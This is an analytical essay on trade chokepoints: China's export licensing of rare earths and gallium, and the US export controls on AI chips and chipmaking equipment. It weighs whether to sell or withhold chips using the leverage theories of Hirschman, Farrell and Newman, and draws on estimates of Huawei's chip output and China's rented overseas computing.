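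The October rules would take China much closer to controlling a hub. A licence for raw magnets affects what China itself sells, while a rule about foreign products could let it decide whether a factory in one country may ship a motor containing a trace of Chinese metal to a customer in another. Teer regards this as the worst case, since China could then restrict a large part of the trade between third countries.

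China has also gained a version of the panopticon effect. To get a licence, foreign companies have had to give details of their production sites, products and final customers. Chinese officials can use these details to map whole industries, including arms production. American officials got their information from messages already passing through SWIFT, whereas China gets new information by making disclosure a condition of supply. The licences also allow China to single out a country. In early 2026 it stopped exporting some materials to Japan because Prime Minister Takaichi had said that Japanese forces could intervene if China attacked Taiwan.

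Farrell was right that other countries could, in principle, replace China. In 1990 most rare earth mining was still in the West, as was almost 90% of gallium refining and more than half of germanium refining. But other countries have not moved quickly. Teer judges that American, Japanese and especially European efforts are not on track to replace either the volume or the range of Chinese production within the next decade. A smelter in Tennessee that will refine germanium, a $7.4 billion project backed by the American government, is due to begin full construction in 2027 and open in phases from 2029.

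The main obstacle is money, because a company that opens a refinery outside China has to expect China to lower the price. China stockpiled about 948 tonnes of gallium between 2005 and 2020, around 31% of all output, and could sell enough of it to ruin a new competitor. MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, similarly argues that if Beijing loosened licences for a while, the first firms to invest elsewhere could lose their customers. So each firm would prefer to let another invest first.

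China has also been careful about how hard it presses. It let exports of most materials rise again in the second half of 2025, though to lower levels than before. Companies told MERICS that the licences seemed to cover what their factories needed but left nothing to stockpile. A total cut-off would be a much stronger reason to build refineries at any price. The International Energy Agency, cited by Teer, estimates that losing all Chinese rare earths and magnets would cost the United States and the European Union alone just under 3.5 trillion dollars a year. In a sense, Farrell's prediction is still untested, because China has stopped short of the point at which he expected others to act. But he also assumed that a threat has to be extreme to be useful, and China gained a lot with a moderate one.

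### When everyone has a chokepoint

Farrell and Newman warned in 2019 that the more a powerful state used its hubs, the more others would try to leave them or find hubs of their own. They noted that China had begun to rethink its reliance on foreign chips after Washington cut off the telecoms company ZTE. By 2025 they thought this was happening. "The Weaponized World Economy", their essay in *Foreign Affairs*, treats the trade deal that Washington announced with China that June as the moment when the United States began to have its own methods used against it.

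Farrell (2026), in *The chokepoint view has a massive blind spot*, argues that governments now see the world economy mainly as a set of chokepoints to seize or escape. He presents a new essay, written with Newman and Yeling Tan, that applies Robert Jervis's security dilemma to trade. When one country arms itself for safety, its neighbours feel threatened and arm too, and all of them end up less safe. In the same way, a government that collects chokepoints as insurance gives every other government a reason to do the same. For example, Farrell writes that the more chip-making machines Washington stops a Dutch company from selling to China, the more likely China is to withhold rare earths.

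By contrast, the political scientist Joseph Nye argued plausibly that states whose economies and computer systems are entangled are less likely to attack each other, because they would damage themselves. The truce of 2025 looks like an example, since both sides backed off after each had shown that it could hurt the other badly. Teer wants Europe to gain this kind of protection by threatening to withhold its own semiconductor technology and by keeping its industries indispensable to both China and the United States.

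This persuasively explains why the truce began, but it is less clear that the deterrent will last. Suppose a government would gain 20 by cutting off its rival and lose 50 if the rival retaliated. It should hold back if it thinks the chance of retaliation is above 40%. If it finds substitutes that reduce its loss to 25, it should hold back only if it thinks the chance is above 80%, and if they reduce the loss to 15, even certain retaliation would not stop it. Both governments have used the truce to look for substitutes. China wants to make its own advanced chips, and the United States is paying for refineries. Each project is sensible self-protection and weakens the other side's threat. The side that expects to fall behind may prefer to use its chokepoint while it still can.

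Mutual deterrence also protects only those who can retaliate. Japan lost supplies over a remark about Taiwan a few months after Washington secured its truce. European companies suffered in a dispute that began between two other powers, and China then used their need for licences to press the European Union to end its tariffs on Chinese electric cars. The European Union has its own chokepoints, but Farrell thinks it is badly placed to use them because it shares the relevant powers with its member states.

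A government may also care less about the damage from a stoppage when more is at stake. Teer thinks China might cut off minerals entirely during a war over Taiwan or in the run-up to one, especially if Europe joined in sanctions. A government that had already accepted the losses of a war would probably not change its mind over losing some imports.

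## AI chips: whether to sell or to refuse

Chinese companies want American AI chips much as Bulgarian growers wanted German customers. Washington can also restrict nearly every factory and machine that could supply those chips. Since 2022 the United States has used export controls, which forbid certain sales abroad or require a licence for them, to limit what China can buy.

Engineers design an AI chip with specialised software. A factory then prints the design onto silicon with lithography machines, which project patterns of light. It packages the result with high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep the processor busy. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured supplier concentration at several of these steps with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, where 10,000 means a single supplier. The most advanced lithography scores 10,000, advanced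 packaging 8,100 and high-bandwidth memory 4,174. Cloud computing, much nearer the final user, scores only 1,410.

| Step | Main suppliers | China's substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Design software | Synopsys and Cadence (United States), Siemens (Germany) | Domestic tools, weaker for advanced chips |
| Chip design | Nvidia (United States) | Huawei, about four years behind |
| Lithography | ASML (Netherlands), sole maker of the most advanced machines | Probably none at that level until after 2030 |
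| Fabrication and packaging | TSMC (Taiwan) | SMIC, which fits about half as many transistors into the same area |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | CXMT, two generations behind |

Most of the estimates in the last column come from the research group Epoch AI.

Several of these suppliers are outside the United States, and a country can normally control only what leaves its own territory. Washington gets around this with the foreign direct product rule, which applies American export law to a foreign chip if it was made with certain American technology or software, or in a plant that relies on American equipment. TSMC's plants rely on such equipment, so the company needs an American licence to send a controlled chip from Taiwan to China, even if no part of the chip enters the United States. A related rule covers foreign goods that contain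 more than a set share of controlled American parts. Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026), in *Throwing sand in the chips*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, add that Washington also lobbies allies to pass their own controls, as Japan and the Netherlands did in 2023. Farrell and Newman argue that a state needs jurisdiction over a hub to use it, and the foreign direct product rule gives the United States jurisdiction over hubs in other countries.

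### From the first controls to the November rule

Washington cut Huawei off from American technology in 2019, and in October 2022 it restricted sales to all of China. According to CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, it wanted to deny China the best AI chips, the tools to design and make its own, and the components for building such tools. The rules set technical limits on chips, and Nvidia designed two models for China, the A800 and H800, that stayed just below one of those limits. The government added both to the controlled list in 2023. Nvidia then sold China a weaker chip, the H20, which earned it $12–15 billion in 2024, according to Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026).

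The policy then changed direction several times. In April 2025, three months after the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised the industry with a cheap and capable model, the Commerce Department banned the H20, and Nvidia wrote off $5.5 billion. In July the department lifted the ban, but Beijing told Chinese companies not to buy the chip. In December President Trump allowed sales of the H200, which is more powerful than the H20 but weaker than Nvidia's best. Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, but by mid-May 2026 none had bought any.

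According to Betz (2026), in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips in the quarter it reported in November 2026, then stopped shipping them although it still had American approval. The sales made up about 2% of Nvidia's $115.8 billion revenue that quarter.

Chinese companies had meanwhile found another way to use American chips, by renting them in other countries. A Biden administration rule of January 2025 would have required licences for AI chips across most of the world, but the Trump administration declined to enforce it and did not replace it for eighteen months. During that time, billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centres that Chinese AI companies used, according to AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026).

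The Commerce Department issued a replacement rule on 16 November 2026. A company now needs a licence to ship controlled chips anywhere if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide significant computing power to firms headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for significant computing power as 12 million units of processing performance. That is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the 2022 model that analysts use as a standard unit. Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. Shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil also need a licence, unless the buyer is an American company.

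### What each side gets from a sale

Hirschman's advice was for a large state trading with small neighbours whose armies it had little reason to fear. Applying his argument to chips means extending it, because China is a rival and the United States has to count China's supply effect as a cost. An AI chip sold to China has a supply effect because China can use it to train models or run military systems. The sale also gives the United States an influence effect, because Chinese developers come to rely on a supplier that Washington can stop. Refusing to sell denies China the chip but ends that influence. In the formula that Clayton and colleagues use, the loss from a stoppage depends on how much the country still buys, so a country that buys nothing loses nothing.

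Washington can still offer to resume sales, but the offer matters only to a government that wants the chips and expects the sales to last.

Chips also give the seller less leverage than crops or ammunition, which get used up. A chip keeps working for years after deliveries stop, so the buyer keeps most of the supply effect. Rented computing is closer to the trade Hirschman described, because the owner of a data centre can cut off a customer the same day. The owner also knows who its customers are, which gives it a modest panopticon effect. Washington could therefore use the November licences to close the overseas data centres to Chinese firms, or grant licences freely and keep the power to withdraw them.

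The better choice depends heavily on timing. Suppose that keeping chips from China is worth 10 a year to Washington, and that after five years of sales the threat of a stoppage would be worth 100 in a crisis. Refusing for five years gains 50, so selling does better only if a crisis is more than 50% likely to come while China is still dependent. People who expect AI to transform military and economic power within a few years will want to refuse now, while those who expect slower change have more reason to build up dependence. Brookings quotes the journalist Timothy B. Lee making a similar point about the Biden rule, which he thought "optimized for a world where transformative AI emerges within 3–5 years".

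### Selling chips but not the machines

The United States could also sell chips while withholding the equipment to make them. This resembles the policy in Hirschman's table of hindering a partner's industry to keep the partner dependent, and for a time it seemed to work. American pressure on the Dutch government stopped SMIC from getting its first advanced lithography machine in 2019. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) argues that SMIC would otherwise probably have become the world's second-largest maker of advanced AI chips. It also argues that Chinese firms still wanted large numbers of American chips because they could not get enough at home.

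The controls on less advanced equipment seem to have been much less effective. Bonnet and colleagues used monthly trade figures from January 2017 to August 2024 to compare exports of US-restricted products to China with exports of other products and exports to other countries. American chip exports to China fell by about 21%, though this result is only marginally significant. American equipment exports did not change significantly. But equipment exports to China from other countries rose by 66% on average, or about $11.45 billion a year, with increases of 139% for the European Union and 65% for Japan. Chinese buyers apparently turned to countries that still allowed sales, and probably stocked up before those countries tightened their own rules.

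This is good evidence that a country can't enforce a stoppage alone when its allies make the same goods. It is weaker evidence about the most advanced chips, because the trade figures don't separate the latest machines from older ones. China could have bought many European machines for making car chips and still been unable to match TSMC.

### The arguments for selling, refusing and bargaining

According to Brookings, the Trump administration allowed sales of the H200 to make Chinese companies dependent on second-rate Nvidia chips, so that they would not bother to develop good ones. Kate Koren, a former Commerce Department official, told Reuters that Nvidia and Jensen Huang were key drivers of the argument for selling. Software is the best reason to think the plan could work. Developers write their programs for Nvidia's CUDA software, and Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of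 the West on compute* describes the Chinese alternatives as unstable, poorly documented and full of bugs. Each year of sales adds to the programs a Chinese company would have to rewrite if it switched. Companies that stay with Nvidia also leave Huawei with fewer customers.

The case for refusing starts from China's shortage of computing power. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) argued that DeepSeek's success was a reason to tighten the controls, because the company had benefited from gaps in them, including one in the 2022 rules that allowed sales of chips that performed almost as well as the banned ones. RAND wanted the H20 banned too, because running a model for many users, like training one, takes a lot of computing power. Asia Society's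 *America's Technology Siege Is Working* rejects the claim that the controls backfired by speeding up China's search for self-sufficiency. If Beijing wanted its own chips anyway, selling would give China more computing power now without creating lasting dependence.

A government can also bargain with the controls. Trump has threatened or imposed technology restrictions ahead of high-level meetings with China, and the Commerce Department announced the November rule as he left for Asia to meet Xi Jinping. Washington had already softened some chip controls in 2025 to get Chinese rare earths, so easing them clearly had some value to Beijing. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) doubts that they are valuable enough, and expects export controls alone largely to fail even at slowing Chinese AI. Bargaining also conflicts with the other two policies. Washington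 cannot reliably deny China chips if it may lift the ban in return for a concession, and a Chinese company takes a risk by building its software around chips whose licence Washington may revoke before the next summit.

Beijing's conduct is the strongest evidence against selling chips to gain influence. Hirschman expected people whose living depends on a trade to press their government to keep it, and Chinese technology companies did want Nvidia's chips. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent had rushed to buy the H20, and they have good reason not to depend on Huawei, which competes with them in cloud computing. But their government overruled them, showing the resistance to dependence that Hirschman described in 1978. Brookings argues that Chinese officials had learned from the H20 that Washington would ban a chip once Chinese firms became good at using it.

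### How much China can replace

China has cut its dependence on Nvidia much faster than it has learned to replace Nvidia's chips. Eye on China's *Where Are They Now* reports that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell from over 95% to under 60%, while the share of its AI chips that China supplied itself rose from under 10% in 2020 to 41% in 2025. In June 2026 Brookings put the American share at zero, but later H200 sales show that this was premature as a forecast.

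Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, compared with 5.9 million for Nvidia. Huawei's chips are also much weaker, so its estimated output amounts to 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* reports that Huawei's 2026 chip will be less powerful than the one before it, according to the company's own plans. Huawei probably chose smaller pieces of silicon because too many of the large ones SMIC makes are defective.

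Even these numbers overstate what Chinese industry can make on its own. Epoch AI thinks memory is the main bottleneck and estimates that about a third of Huawei's 2026 chips will use foreign memory that the company stockpiled or smuggled. If Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028. Many of its earlier chips also contained silicon from TSMC, because a shell company had illegally obtained more than 2 million chips there by 2024. The 41% self-sufficiency figure probably counts many of these as Chinese.

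In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has room for 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. They counted cooling units on satellite images to estimate how much power the buildings could use, then worked out how many chips would fit. The estimate makes Horinger one of China's largest AI data centres, with about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. It runs almost entirely on the Ascend 910C, which Huawei made with TSMC silicon and Korean memory.

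Electricity is not the main constraint. China has over 24 gigawatts of data centres of all kinds and the United States has 56, according to *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026). That gap is far smaller than the one in chips.

Much of the missing computing power has come from abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) relays a forecast in the *South China Morning Post* that Chinese companies will rent foreign capacity equivalent to about 1 million H100s in 2026, slightly more than Huawei's whole output for the year, and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Brookings called the use of overseas data centres marginal, which seems inconsistent with these numbers. The forecast predates the November rule, and if Washington enforces the rule strictly, China could lose more computing power than Huawei could replace in a year. Smuggled Nvidia chips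 add to the total, though it's unclear how much. AI Frontiers infers from the many small cases that the volume is significant.

Substitution has gone further for running finished models. DeepSeek already handles substantial traffic for its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips. On 1 December 2026 it reported that, over a two-hour period, the system produced about 138 tokens (pieces of words) per second for each request. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that DeepSeek has also published the software, so other companies can move to Huawei with less work. This weakens the argument that Nvidia's software would keep Chinese developers dependent. But the same software also runs on Nvidia's chips, and handling users' requests is easier on weak hardware than training a leading model. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek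 Symbiosis*, expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei by 2027 or 2028.

### What Beijing had already planned

China was spending heavily on chip factories long before the controls of October 2022. Its Made in China 2025 plan set a target of supplying 70% of the country's chips from domestic production by 2025, and a state fund put about $20 billion into the industry, then another $28 billion from 2019. Bonnet and colleagues credit these long-planned investments for the sharp rise in China's share of world chip production in 2023. They had no separate figures for advanced chips, so their data cannot show whether the controls held back production of those, but Epoch AI's estimates strongly suggest that the controls did.

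Beijing also has a record of shutting out foreign firms even when no one has threatened to cut off their services. In the early 2000s it refused to let Visa and Mastercard handle domestic payments so that China UnionPay could grow, although the foreign networks were better. Mastercard processed its first domestic transaction in China only in 2024. So China might eventually have pushed Nvidia out regardless of what Washington did.

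But Beijing had let Nvidia take over 95% of the market, and it began to block purchases only after Washington had banned the H20 and then allowed it again. Companies such as DeepSeek also had little reason to struggle with Huawei's software while they could buy Nvidia's chips freely. The controls probably did not cause China's plan to make its own chips, but they made Chinese companies and officials much more willing to use Chinese chips. The controls also made those chips scarcer and worse by keeping the best machines and memory out of China. Neither side of the dispute is wrong about what the controls did, because China's greater willingness to use its own chips reduces American influence, while the shortage and lower quality of those chips reduce China's computing power.

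### America's own suppliers

Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, but TSMC makes them. Akimitsu estimates that one firm does close to 90% of the advanced packaging that AI chips need, and American companies rely on the Netherlands for lithography and largely on South Korea for memory. An input like packaging is a small part of a chip's total cost, so a higher price matters little, but losing the input altogether would stop production.

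American control over this supply chain also depends on other governments, whose companies profit when American firms withhold sales, as the European and Japanese equipment sales show. In the study by Bonnet and colleagues, Taiwan was the only supplier outside the United States whose exports of chips and equipment to China fell. They attribute the drop to Taiwan's close ties with the American industry.

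Those ties leave the United States exposed. Epoch AI expects SMIC to make most of Huawei's newest chips, so the controls have pushed China to rely less on Taiwan's factories, while Nvidia still relies on them. If a war or blockade stopped production in Taiwan, China would lose the foreign chips it rents and smuggles, but American AI companies would lose almost their entire supply of new chips.
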